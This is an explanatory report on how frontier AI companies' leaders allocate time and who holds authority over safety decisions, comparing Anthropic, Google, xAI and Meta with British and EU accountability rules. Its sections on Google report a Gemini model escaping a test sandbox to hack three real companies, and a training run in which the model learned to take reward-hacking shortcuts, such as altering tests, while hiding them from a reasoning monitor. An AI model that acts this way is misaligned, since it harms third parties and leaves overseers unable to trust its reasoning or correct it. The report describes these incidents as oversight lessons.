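In Dwarkesh Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a podcast interview from February 2026, Amodei said that with 2,500 employees it had become harder to take a direct part in training models, launching them and building products, and very difficult to get involved in every detail. He estimated that he spent a third of his time, perhaps 40 per cent, on keeping the company's culture good.

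If Amodei works the 62.5 hours a week that Porter and Nohria measured, that comes to 21 to 25 hours. The executives in their study had about 27 hours a week for everything they had decided to push forward. But Amodei's figure is his own guess, and executives who compared such guesses with records of their time found large differences.

Every two weeks he speaks to the whole company for an hour from a three- or four-page document, covering Anthropic's models and products, the rest of the industry and world politics, and then answers questions. He also writes often on the company's internal message system, partly in response to staff surveys. He values this direct contact because messages passed down the chain go through as many as six levels. The talks average only half an hour a week, and he did not say how he spends the rest of the time.

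Culture can partly substitute for oversight by bringing subordinates' aims closer to the leader's. If the health minister and her laboratory director agreed nine times in ten instead of three times in four, the number of unexamined proposals she would have decided differently would fall from 12 a year to about five. Closer agreement also improves the many decisions that never reach her.

It helps much less when everyone shares a mistaken belief. The shuttle managers wanted *Columbia*'s crew home as much as the engineers did, but they wrongly dismissed the foam strike.

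### Half a page and two minutes

Patel asked what a future historian of AI would be most likely to miss. Amodei's answer was partly about speed. He said a leader may have to make 30 other decisions on the same day as an important one, without knowing which will matter. He worried that someone would bring a half-page memo into his office and give him two minutes to choose between A and B, that he would pick B because he had to eat lunch, and that this would turn out to be the most consequential choice of all.

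More working hours would help him only if he knew which memo to spend them on. The health minister had the same difficulty with page 31, and half a page has even less room for such a detail.

Having one direct report keeps many routine requests off Amodei's desk, but it also lets his chief of staff, and managers who work for his sister, largely choose what and how much reaches him. His background makes him better placed than most leaders to notice what a memo omits. Amodei (2026) recounts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he began his career as a biologist, joined the AI field in 2014 and was working on its risks by 2016. General Marshall, by contrast, used an encyclopaedia to try to follow the atomic bomb project.

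A leader can also decide in advance that nobody may make certain choices in two minutes. Truman did this with the third atomic bomb, and Anthropic does it for its most capable models through its safety framework.

### Who decides on safety

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report assesses how dangerous the company's models are and whether their benefits justify the danger. Specialists draft it and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead.

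| Role | Who holds it | Powers under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Jared Kaplan from October 2024; the current policy gives no name | Can refuse to approve a model's development or release; reviews major contracts |
| Chief executive | Dario Amodei | Makes the final decision jointly with the officer |
| Board of directors | Daniela Amodei (chair) | Approves changes to the policy; must approve some Risk Reports |
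| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Must approve the same Risk Reports; can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers |

Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over as Responsible Scaling Officer from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish wrote in November that he leads much of the company's safety work. So safety has not been the officer's whole job. If every senior leader except the chief of staff reports to Daniela Amodei, the officer also works for the executive who runs the business. But the officer shares the final decision with the chief executive, and the procedure does not cover what happens if the two disagree.

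The board and the Trust normally learn of a decision after the two executives have made it. They must approve the Risk Report, however, if the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because rivals' models are already as dangerous. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this as an additional commitment for special cases. The commitment is sensible, since a company under commercial pressure will find that argument especially tempting. But someone first has to judge how heavily the case relies on marginal risk, and the people who write and sign the report are well placed to play that down.

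According to Anthropic, the Trust's members are independent of the company's management and investors, hold no shares in it and receive none of its profits. They include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. The Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, though NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that it has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the share structure as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees side with them.

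A part-time overseer can read two to four Risk Reports a year closely, which no NASA Administrator could have done with the shuttle's 3,233 waivers. But the overseers are still busy, and one of the two members of the board's safety and risk committee, Vas Narasimhan, is chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Because Anthropic is a Delaware company, its directors also owe the duty of oversight that Boeing's shareholders sued over.

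The policy is stronger on getting information to the top. At least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Report, so a researcher among them who knows of a problem can check whether it was left out, as the deaths at Texas City were from BP's annual safety report to John Browne. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, including to an executive who does not report to the officer. The board gets a quarterly update on these complaints, and a complaint about the officer can go to a director.

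### Lapses and a crossed threshold

Anthropic's version history for the policy (Anthropic, 2026) lists four lapses from the first year, which the company found in October 2024 by reviewing its own compliance. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced some test tasks without updating the policy. Some tests had not used basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, and in one area the tests were not designed to show the safety margin that the policy called for. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses posed more than minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between rounds of tests from three months to six.

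An internal review is good at finding a missed deadline, but it is less likely to find that the company's leaders have misjudged how dangerous a model is, because the reviewers work for them. The best evidence on that question comes from METR, one of the organisations that analysed the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic gave METR private data and a fuller version of the August Risk Report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

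The company meets one of the policy's thresholds if AI speeds up AI research enough to double the pace at which models improve. In the autumn Anthropic told prospective investors that it might "imminently" meet this threshold, and on 10 November it told them that it had. A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that both statements can be true, and quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on those it already had.

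This may be the most important decision the policy has called for so far, and Amodei had more than a half-page memo to inform it. Before deciding, the company published a Risk Report, opened its data to METR and warned investors. Once a model itself crosses the threshold, the policy requires a full outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers it.

The faster pace makes the problem of attention harder. METR estimated that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year before. At that rate, a six-monthly Risk Report covers as much progress as a yearly one would have before, but its readers have no more time to understand it. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot, which made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show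 competitors how to go faster.

### What else needed Amodei in 2026

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, gave Amodei until the end of the week to relax the limits on military use of Claude that ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous killing. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that Anthropic announced a rewritten safety policy the same day. In April the company released Claude Mythos Preview, a new model with unusual hacking skills, only to selected organisations. It filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June, published its prospectus on 26 October and listed in November. In the autumn Amodei also published two long essays arguing that the industry should slow down.

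No public record shows how many hours any of this took. Amodei insisted to Bloomberg that he worked no less than other bosses, and gave the talks with the Pentagon as his example. He told Patel that he had written an earlier essay over the winter break because he was struggling to find the time. The coincidence on 24 February is weak evidence of haste, since a company would normally draft such a policy over months. But the chief executive is one of the two people who must propose any change to the policy, and he was facing a government ultimatum when this change took effect.

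Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models, and the new version dropped that commitment. Kaplan told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company argues that if careful developers stop, the least careful ones set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match that model.

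Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with admitting the change in advance, but argues that the company broke promises people had relied on for important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change and joined the company after it made those promises, thinks such specific commitments were a mistake and that ambitious public goals work better.

Anthropic's leaders had enough time and information. They knew the danger and openly put their position in the race ahead of a fixed rule, on the theory that this was safer overall. That theory depends on rivals continuing even if Anthropic stops. OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 show that a company can stop for weeks while its competitors continue, but not that it could withstand stopping for a year.

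### Could the company stop?

By 2023, AI safety researchers were arguing that careful plans tend to fail for organisational reasons, even when the technical ideas are sound. Suppose a company plans to use each model to help make the next one safe, and to stop whenever it can't show that the next one will be safe. Someone has to notice the subtle and unwelcome signs that it is time to stop, and someone must then halt a project that has momentum and find other work for its staff. Researchers who disagree can take what they know to a competitor, and staff who doubt the danger will find ways round slow procedures.

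The argument's conclusion is that leaders must make reliability one of their top three priorities, because the seventh item on a list gets dropped, and must start years before they need it. By Porter and Nohria's figures for executives' time, seven equal priorities would each get less than four hours a week, and three would each get nine.

Amodei's 21 to 25 hours on culture easily pass that test if the culture is the right kind. The culture he described to Patel consists mostly of cooperation, candour and faith in the mission. Candour helps people admit problems, but a reliable organisation also looks for them. Anthropic's published safety goals are some evidence that it does look. The company says they are meant to force through work that would otherwise lose out to commercial priorities. One goal was to develop an in-house method of breaking through its models' safeguards that would match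 hundreds of outside testers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished it in October 2026, almost three months early.

Anthropic does less well on readiness to stop. Under the old policy, a pause was the default once safety measures fell behind. Now the executives have to decide to pause, so anyone who wants a pause has to persuade them, much as OpenAI's on-call staff needed a reason to halt the test in June. Anthropic has since clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and Amodei writes that he would stop if he came to believe AI could not be built safely.

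Some people who accept the argument think it is too mild, because even a third priority gives way whenever it conflicts with the first. No company that sells AI would meet that standard. A partial answer is that a small group of leaders can pursue several aims even if the workforce can follow only one. The Amodeis try to do this by dividing the work, so that Dario can think about danger while Daniela runs the business. This works only if he can overrule her side of the company when the two aims conflict, and the people he would have to overrule do not report directly to him.

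Others reply that organisations rarely develop careful habits unless outsiders force them to, and that nearly all the industries known for reliability answer to a strict regulator. Amodei's November essay likewise proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, limit how fast AI may improve itself, and oblige companies to admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access much like an employee's. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept the evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

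Another reply is that nuclear plants and aircraft carriers are the wrong models, because they repeat a known operation. Companies that design computer chips or self-driving cars build something new each time and can lose billions on one missed fault. They often set up a checking team larger than the design team and reward it for the faults it finds, and the chief executive reviews its evidence before a launch. This suits a leader with little time, because other people look for the faults and the decision comes at a known moment with the evidence prepared. Anthropic's Risk Reports resemble this process in form, but the company's own specialists both draft them and supply most of the criticism. The embedded evaluators who have begun work there could do some of the checking. Under the policy, outside reviewers can publish their disagreements but cannot hold back a model.

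## AI programmes inside larger companies: Google, SpaceX and Meta

OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI, so most of their chief executives' work concerns it. Sundar Pichai runs both Google and its parent company, Alphabet, so he also oversees a search engine, YouTube, Android phones, a cloud-computing business and Waymo's driverless cars. Elon Musk's SpaceX launches rockets and sells satellite internet access, and in February 2026 it took over his AI company, xAI. Mark Zuckerberg's Meta makes most of its money from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Pichai has delegated AI to a division head, while Musk and Zuckerberg are personally involved in it.

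### From Pichai to the laboratory

On 5 August 2026 Pichai put Koray Kavukcuoglu in charge of Google DeepMind, the division that builds the Gemini models. Kavukcuoglu remains the company's chief AI architect and reports directly to Pichai, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*. His predecessor, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, is now its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Hassabis said he was giving up day-to-day operations "so that I have the time and space to focus on the big picture" (Daily Sabah, *DeepMind to be led by Turk as Google shakes up AI division*). According to Constantin's *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (2026), the change moved AI leadership from London to California, and people disagree about why Hassabis stepped back.

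Kavukcuoglu has been at DeepMind for 13 years and started its deep learning team. Pichai trained as a materials engineer and rose through product management, so he depends on Kavukcuoglu for technical detail, much as Stimson depended on Groves. Kavukcuoglu is the closest Google has to a full-time head of its AI programme. But he has strong reasons to launch, because he is responsible for building the models, the research and the Gemini app, and he took over when a promised model was late and prominent researchers had left for OpenAI and Anthropic.

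Google's *Progress Report* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page and Alphabet's annual statement to shareholders (2026) describe several bodies that review the work.

| Body | Who leads it or belongs to it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | Part of Google DeepMind | Approves model releases |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer, and Helen King, a vice-president | Reviews research and projects against Google's AI principles and advises teams |
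| AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg, a co-founder | Works with the council above on extreme risks |
| AGI Futures Council | Senior managers and Alphabet directors | Makes recommendations on long-term opportunities and risks |
| Risk and Compliance Committee | Alphabet directors, since October 2025 | Oversees regulatory and operational risk |

Google DeepMind defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system with the cognitive abilities of the human brain. Only the first body on the list clearly has the power to hold back a model, and that body is part of the division that wants to release the model. Alphabet's directors discuss AI with managers in the AGI Futures Council, but the council deals with the long term and only advises.

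Some shareholders wanted more board oversight of AI. In a proposal reproduced in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, they complained that the board had removed civil and human rights from its committees' written duties in October 2025, just as spending on AI was soaring. In 2026, under 4 per cent of shareholder votes supported adding AI to the audit committee's duties. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the votes, so the result is a poor guide to what other investors think.

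### What has to go to the top

Google tests its most capable models against a list of danger thresholds, such as the ability to help someone with modest means carry out a biological attack. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff must write a safety case for any model that reaches one of the more serious thresholds. Google may release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. For thresholds about AI research, risky uses inside the company, such as letting a model automate that research, need the same approval.

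Google does not say which function is the appropriate one. The February 2025 version of the framework named the councils that might approve the response to a dangerous model, including Legg's. In April 2026 Google added a paragraph on governance, stating that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" but identifying no post or committee. The framework does not require anything to be referred to Pichai. At OpenAI the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and at Anthropic Amodei shares it with the Responsible Scaling Officer.

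Keeping Pichai out of routine approvals is defensible, because a chief executive who signed every safety case would soon be signing them without reading them, like the health minister. But outsiders cannot tell who decided, or whether that person also had a launch date to meet.

The framework also lets Google staff count a rival's public model as a reason to think a Gemini release adds little risk, if that model is equally dangerous and less well protected. Anthropic allows the same argument but, unlike Google, requires its board and its Trust to approve the risk report whenever the report relies heavily on it.

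These rules mattered in October 2026, when Google found that it could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, without safeguards, was approaching thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and evading human oversight (quoted in thezvi, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is 217 pages long. At the health minister's reading speed of forty pages an hour, Pichai would need about five and a half hours to read it, more than a chief executive with six equal priorities gives each of them in a week.

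### Break-ins that took four months to come out

In May 2026 a Gemini model broke into the systems of three companies during a test of its hacking skills. Irregular, an Israeli firm running the test for Google, had told the model to steal information from a fictional company. Real companies shared names used in the test, and a fault in the test environment gave the model internet access. It guessed a password in one case and found working ones in a public database in the other two, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*. Google says the model stopped each time once it identified the systems as real.

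TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* reports that Google learned of the hacks only in late July. RMF24's *Google ujawnia. Jego sztuczna inteligencja włamała się do trzech obcych systemów* says Irregular had reviewed its own tests after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach. The Wall Street Journal made the hacks public on 18 September.

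For about two months, Google did not know about the break-ins. Its contractor had not noticed them, and apparently nobody at Google was watching the test closely enough to notice either. Over the next seven weeks or so, Google investigated, made sure that the three companies heard, and told federal agencies. Because the break-ins had caused no harm, Google did not think they warranted a public announcement, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Sydney Von Arx, who heads an AI safety group called the Nightingale Collective, criticised Google for disclosing the incidents too late and for ruling out a more serious problem too quickly.

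Google's reasoning resembles BP's at Texas City, where BP gave a near miss little weight because nobody had been hurt. Other companies were using the same contractor, and a prompt announcement in July might have helped them check their own tests, though Irregular says it told all the laboratories concerned. No public record shows when Pichai heard about the incident, or whether Kavukcuoglu learned of it during the handover, which took place within two weeks of Irregular's warning.

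Two days before the story broke, Legg warned that AI must not outpace the controls on it, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He was launching an institute for public debate about AGI at the time, so he has other work besides heading the council on extreme risks.

Google did act on the weakness. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reports that when Google announced Gemini 4 Argon in October, it gave the model first to selected cyber defenders and said that four kinds of safeguard, including the security of test environments, needed strengthening before wider release.

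### A penalty in the wrong place

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, disclosed a different kind of mistake. Models such as Gemini write out their reasoning before they answer, and Google uses software to check that reasoning for signs of trouble. During training, a model earns a score for each answer, and it sometimes finds a shortcut that earns the score without doing the task. A model asked to repair a program might alter the test that checks the repair. Developers penalise such shortcuts, but in one training run Google accidentally applied the penalty to the written reasoning as well.

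A model under that penalty can improve its score by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reproduces Google's figures. Words about shortcuts became 61 per cent rarer in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its answers rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. In a similar run without the mistake, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

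Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and the number grew by the same 26 per cent.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

Anyone who relied on the reasoning would have thought the model's behaviour had improved slightly, when it had worsened and the model was hiding four times as much. A chart of the 61 per cent fall would have reassured an executive, as BP's injury rate did.

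It was a small run, and Google did not use it for any model it released. Its researchers measured the effect by analysing a run that already existed. It is unclear from Google's account who first spotted the mistake, or how long the run had been going by then. Whoever spotted it must have known which text the scoring software could see, and a chief executive will not know that about one training run among hundreds. Pichai could read all 217 pages and still be unable to find such an error himself.

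He could, however, ask for a rule and for proof that staff follow it. Google already has a rule to avoid training its models against the software that reads their reasoning. The mistake shows that such a rule needs an automatic check before each run starts, and a chief executive can reasonably ask whether one exists. Google deserves some credit for publishing an embarrassing error that nobody outside the company would have discovered.

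### Musk's hours

Musk runs Tesla and SpaceX, and also has a brain-implant company and a tunnelling company. He has often claimed to work far more than the 62.5 hours a week Porter and Nohria measured, and in May 2025 he wrote that he was back to working around the clock and sleeping in conference, server and factory rooms. Nobody has published a diary of his time. If he worked 100 hours a week, gave half of them to SpaceX and spent half of those on AI, SpaceX's AI programme would get 25 hours, far more than Pichai could spare for Google's.

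How he spends the hours matters more. By his own accounts, his work at the data centres in and around Memphis, Tennessee, has been about getting them built fast, which meant finding gas turbines, obtaining permits, and cooling and connecting the chips. A construction manager could solve all of these problems without learning whether the model that runs on the chips would help somebody make a nerve agent.

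A leader who is on site can still lack important information, even about the machinery. Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, recounts that in December 2022 staff at Twitter told Musk they would need months to move the servers out of a data centre in Sacramento. Musk flew there, pulled out a plug himself and had a crew start loading trucks. The site was unstable for weeks afterwards. Musk later called the move a mistake, and said staff had told him that Twitter had spare capacity elsewhere but not that its software contained 70,000 references to Sacramento. Perhaps he didn't hear this because people had learned that he did not welcome objections.

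xAI does test its models. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use and loss of control, and assesses whether the model could help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. A draft of the company's safety framework from early 2025 promised to appoint a "risk owner" for each main danger. No public document appears to name those people, or anyone with the authority to hold back a release.

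After former employees told The Verge in February 2026 that safety at xAI was dead, Musk replied that safety was everybody's job, and that Tesla and SpaceX had no separate safety team either. Rickover might have partly agreed, since he also made his designers responsible for safety, but he put safety first himself. CNN reported in January 2026 that Musk had complained to staff about restrictions on Grok's image generator, weeks before users used it to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. If that is accurate, he had the time and information to oversee the image generator, and preferred fewer restrictions.

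The comparison with rockets is also incomplete because no one outside SpaceX has to approve a new version of Grok. The company needs a licence from the FAA for each launch or series of launches, and NASA examined its crew capsule for years before putting astronauts in it.

### Zuckerberg's thirty direct reports

Zuckerberg has said that 25 to 30 people report to him directly and that he doesn't hold regular one-to-one meetings with them because he talks to them whenever something comes up. By Graicunas's formula, he would have between 419 million and 16 billion relationships to manage. Many of the company presidents in the 1951 survey also wanted to deal with more people directly. Meeting each of thirty people for half an hour a week would take 15 hours, nearly a quarter of a normal chief executive's week.

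In 2025 Zuckerberg spent much more of his time on AI. Unhappy with Meta's models, he recruited researchers himself, some of them at his homes, and reportedly had desks moved so that the new group would sit near him. He chose Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI, to head the new laboratory. Zuckerberg is a programmer and can follow much of what the researchers tell him.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Meta and xAI among twelve companies that have published safety frameworks. Under Meta's framework, from February 2025, the company has reason to stop developing a model if the model would make a catastrophe newly possible and Meta cannot make it safe. Senior decision-makers judge whether a model has reached that point. Meta did not name them, so the public cannot tell whether Zuckerberg is one of them or only the person they answer to.

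Evidence about a less catastrophic danger suggests that Zuckerberg does make the decisions. In a lawsuit over the safety of children on Meta's services, New Mexico's attorney general alleges that Zuckerberg approved letting minors use AI companions after safety staff had warned that the chatbots could hold sexual conversations. The state relies on internal documents that became public in January 2026. Meta says the state picked them selectively. If the allegation is true, the warning reached Zuckerberg, and his closeness to the programme did not change the outcome.

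### Who could say no

| | Google | SpaceX | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the models | A division head stands between Pichai and the work | Musk often deals with engineers directly | Zuckerberg works beside the researchers |
| Leader's technical knowledge | Product management; Kavukcuoglu knows the science | Physics degree, and long experience of rockets and factories | Programming |
| Who can hold back a model | Launch Review forum | Nobody publicly named | Unnamed senior decision-makers |
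| Who holds most of the shareholders' votes | Page and Brin | Musk | Zuckerberg |

Pichai, the most distant of the three, is the most likely not to hear about a problem. He is also the only one whom somebody else could dismiss. At SpaceX and Meta, an engineer who wants to stop a release may find it easier to reach the chief executive, but has no effective appeal if he refuses, because the board's members owe their seats to his votes. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so its directors are also outside the reach of the Delaware courts that let Boeing's shareholders sue.

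Google's leaders have shown that they will stop a model. They announced Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 for release in June and then abandoned it, according to Bloomberg's sources, as summarised in iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*. An analyst put the cost of training such a model at up to $400 million. Nobody has publicly given safety as the reason, so the episode shows only that Google can absorb the cost of stopping. Its large advertising business means it can afford to lose a model more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic can. Meta has the same advantage, if Zuckerberg wants to use it.

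## Rules that name a responsible leader or reserve a leader's time

Sundar Pichai, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg decide for themselves how closely to follow their companies' AI programmes, but British officials and bankers have less freedom. The British government appoints a named official to answer for each of its largest projects, and the appointment letter often states how much of the working week the job should take. British banks must name a senior manager for each main area of risk. Since 2025 officials in Europe and the United States have also made rules about who is responsible for safety inside frontier AI companies, but none reserves any of a leader's time.

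### Britain's senior responsible owners

A senior responsible owner is accountable for one government project, such as a railway, a warship or a new benefits system. Departments publish the letters that appoint these officials. Government Project Delivery, which sets standards for the civil service's project managers, tells departments that each letter should cover the owner's time commitment and how long the owner will stay in the role.

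Appointment letters for senior responsible owners (SROs) vary in how much of the owner's time they require. The Cabinet Office's *SRO letter Transforming Public Procurement* (2024) asks for "at least 50%". The Cabinet Office's *Appointment as Senior Responsible Owner (SRO) for the Vetting Transformation Programme (VTP)* (2021) sets 50 per cent for an official who also ran the agency that carries out security checks on government staff. The Home Office's *I LEAP SRO letter of appointment* (2021), for a system that shares police alerts with other countries, tells the owner to do the job "alongside your other responsibilities". Half of a 37-hour week is 18.5 hours, about four times what a chief executive with six equal priorities can give each one.

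*Appointment as Senior Responsible Owner for the Service Modernisation Programme* (Schofield and Singh, 2026) makes the owner's job full-time until the programme closes, which the department expects in early 2031. The programme is changing benefit services that about 20 million people use. The department and the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA), which has overseen major projects since April 2025, must both agree to any change in the owner's hours or tenure. This requirement protects the owner's time better than a set percentage alone, because the department cannot give the owner a second job without NISTA's agreement.

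Appointment letters sometimes come late. Schofield and Singh signed one on 30 June 2026 for a job that had begun in April 2025. In July 2026, Marks confirmed an owner who had held the post since November 2022 (*Appointment as senior responsible owner for the Single Customs Platform (SCP) Programme*, 2026). Unless earlier letters covered these gaps, one owner went over a year, and the other more than three and a half years, with nothing in writing that reserved their time for the job.

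British auditors and members of Parliament have complained for years about project owners who leave early or have too little time. According to Civil Service World's *NAO highlights continued turnover of major project leaders across government*, on a 2016 National Audit Office report, only four of the 73 projects in the major projects portfolio since it began had kept one owner throughout. A National Crime Agency project had changed owners five times since September 2012. By contrast, the director of the US Navy's reactor programme serves for eight years.

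UK Defence Journal reports that the leaders responsible for the Ministry of Defence's largest projects, which include new nuclear-armed submarines, often work part-time and have no formal qualification in project management. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee warned in 2021 that this could waste taxpayers' money.

No published study seems to show whether projects with full-time owners turn out better. The government publishes both the letters and regular ratings of its major projects, so a researcher could compare them. But the comparison might mislead, because departments have good reason to give their most troubled projects a full-time owner, which would make full-time owners look less effective than they are. A part-time owner may also have useful authority elsewhere. The head of the vetting agency, for example, could tell the staff who would use the new system to change how they worked.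 Schofield and Singh tell even their full-time owner to appoint a full-time programme director, and an owner with only half of each week for the project would need a director even more.

### A named manager for each risk in a bank

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that top bankers had escaped blame by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and now covers most financial firms.

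British regulators must approve each senior manager at a bank before that person starts work. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank draws up a map of who is responsible for what, so that every important area has a named manager. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can look up who was responsible for that area, and can fine or ban that manager if it shows that they did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Under Delaware's duty of oversight, by contrast, directors are liable only for bad faith. The original British law would have made managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but the government dropped that requirement before it took effect.

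Senior managers may delegate, but they must choose a suitable person and oversee that person's work effectively. The duty does not specify a number of hours, and a regulator judges afterwards whether the manager gave the work enough attention.

In 2018 the bank TSB moved about five million customers to a new computer system, and as many as 1.9 million of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined Carlos Abarca, its former chief information officer, £81,620 for not making sure the bank had enough evidence that its supplier was ready. His mistake was failing to ask, since nobody had hidden an existing warning from him. Stimson made a similar mistake about where the atomic bomb would fall on Hiroshima.

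Evidence that the regime has changed behaviour is encouraging but weak. In a 2020 review by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, about 95 per cent of the firms that responded said the regime was improving how individuals behaved, but they were answering their own regulator. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, found in 2019 that many banks could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business. There is no comparison group because the regime applied to every bank at once, and other banking rules were changing at the same time. Regulators have fined few senior managers. In 2025 the government and the regulators proposed to simplify the regime, partly by cutting the number of posts that need approval in advance.

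Financial rules also protect the people who check risks. Under FCA guidance, a firm's chief risk officer should challenge any business plan that exceeds the amount of risk the board has accepted. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Risk Management* requires a ring-fenced bank (the part of a large banking group that holds ordinary customers' deposits) to make sure its chief risk officer does not do the same job for another part of the group.

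European Union law comes closest to reserving leaders' own time. Since 2014 a director of a large bank may hold at most one executive and two non-executive directorships, or four non-executive ones, with posts in the same group counting as one. Directors must also commit enough time to the job. If AI companies had to follow the limit on directorships, Musk could not run both Tesla and SpaceX as an executive director. The limit would not affect Vas Narasimhan, who runs Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, unless he held several other directorships. It restricts how many posts directors hold, but not how they divide their time within each one.

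### Europe's code for AI companies

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable AI models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, sets out an accepted way to comply. It divides responsibility among four groups:

| Job | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another independent body |
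| Ownership of the risk | Top executives who run the risky work, such as the head of research or of product |
| Support and monitoring | At least one top executive who does not also run research or product |
| Assurance that the system works | An internal audit chief or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

This arrangement would have separated jobs that frontier AI companies have combined, as Anthropic did when its chief science officer became Responsible Scaling Officer. Under it, Mia Glaese at OpenAI could own the risk but not monitor it, because she also runs research. Saachi Jain could monitor it only if OpenAI counted her among its top executives.

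The separation addresses a leader's priorities, since the executive who checks a model has no product to launch. The code also calls for giving the people responsible for risk enough staff, money, information and computing power, but it does not list time with the chief executive. The resource requirement could have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was short of computing power.

Under the code, a developer must tell the EU's AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. With that deadline, regulators would have heard of the Gemini break-ins weeks before the public did, but not before Google, because the five days start only after someone at the company has noticed the problem.

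The code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that do not sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

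### California, New York and the White House

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), the most advanced developers must publish safety frameworks, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both laws require companies to give details of their internal governance, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* notes, but companies can choose their own arrangements.

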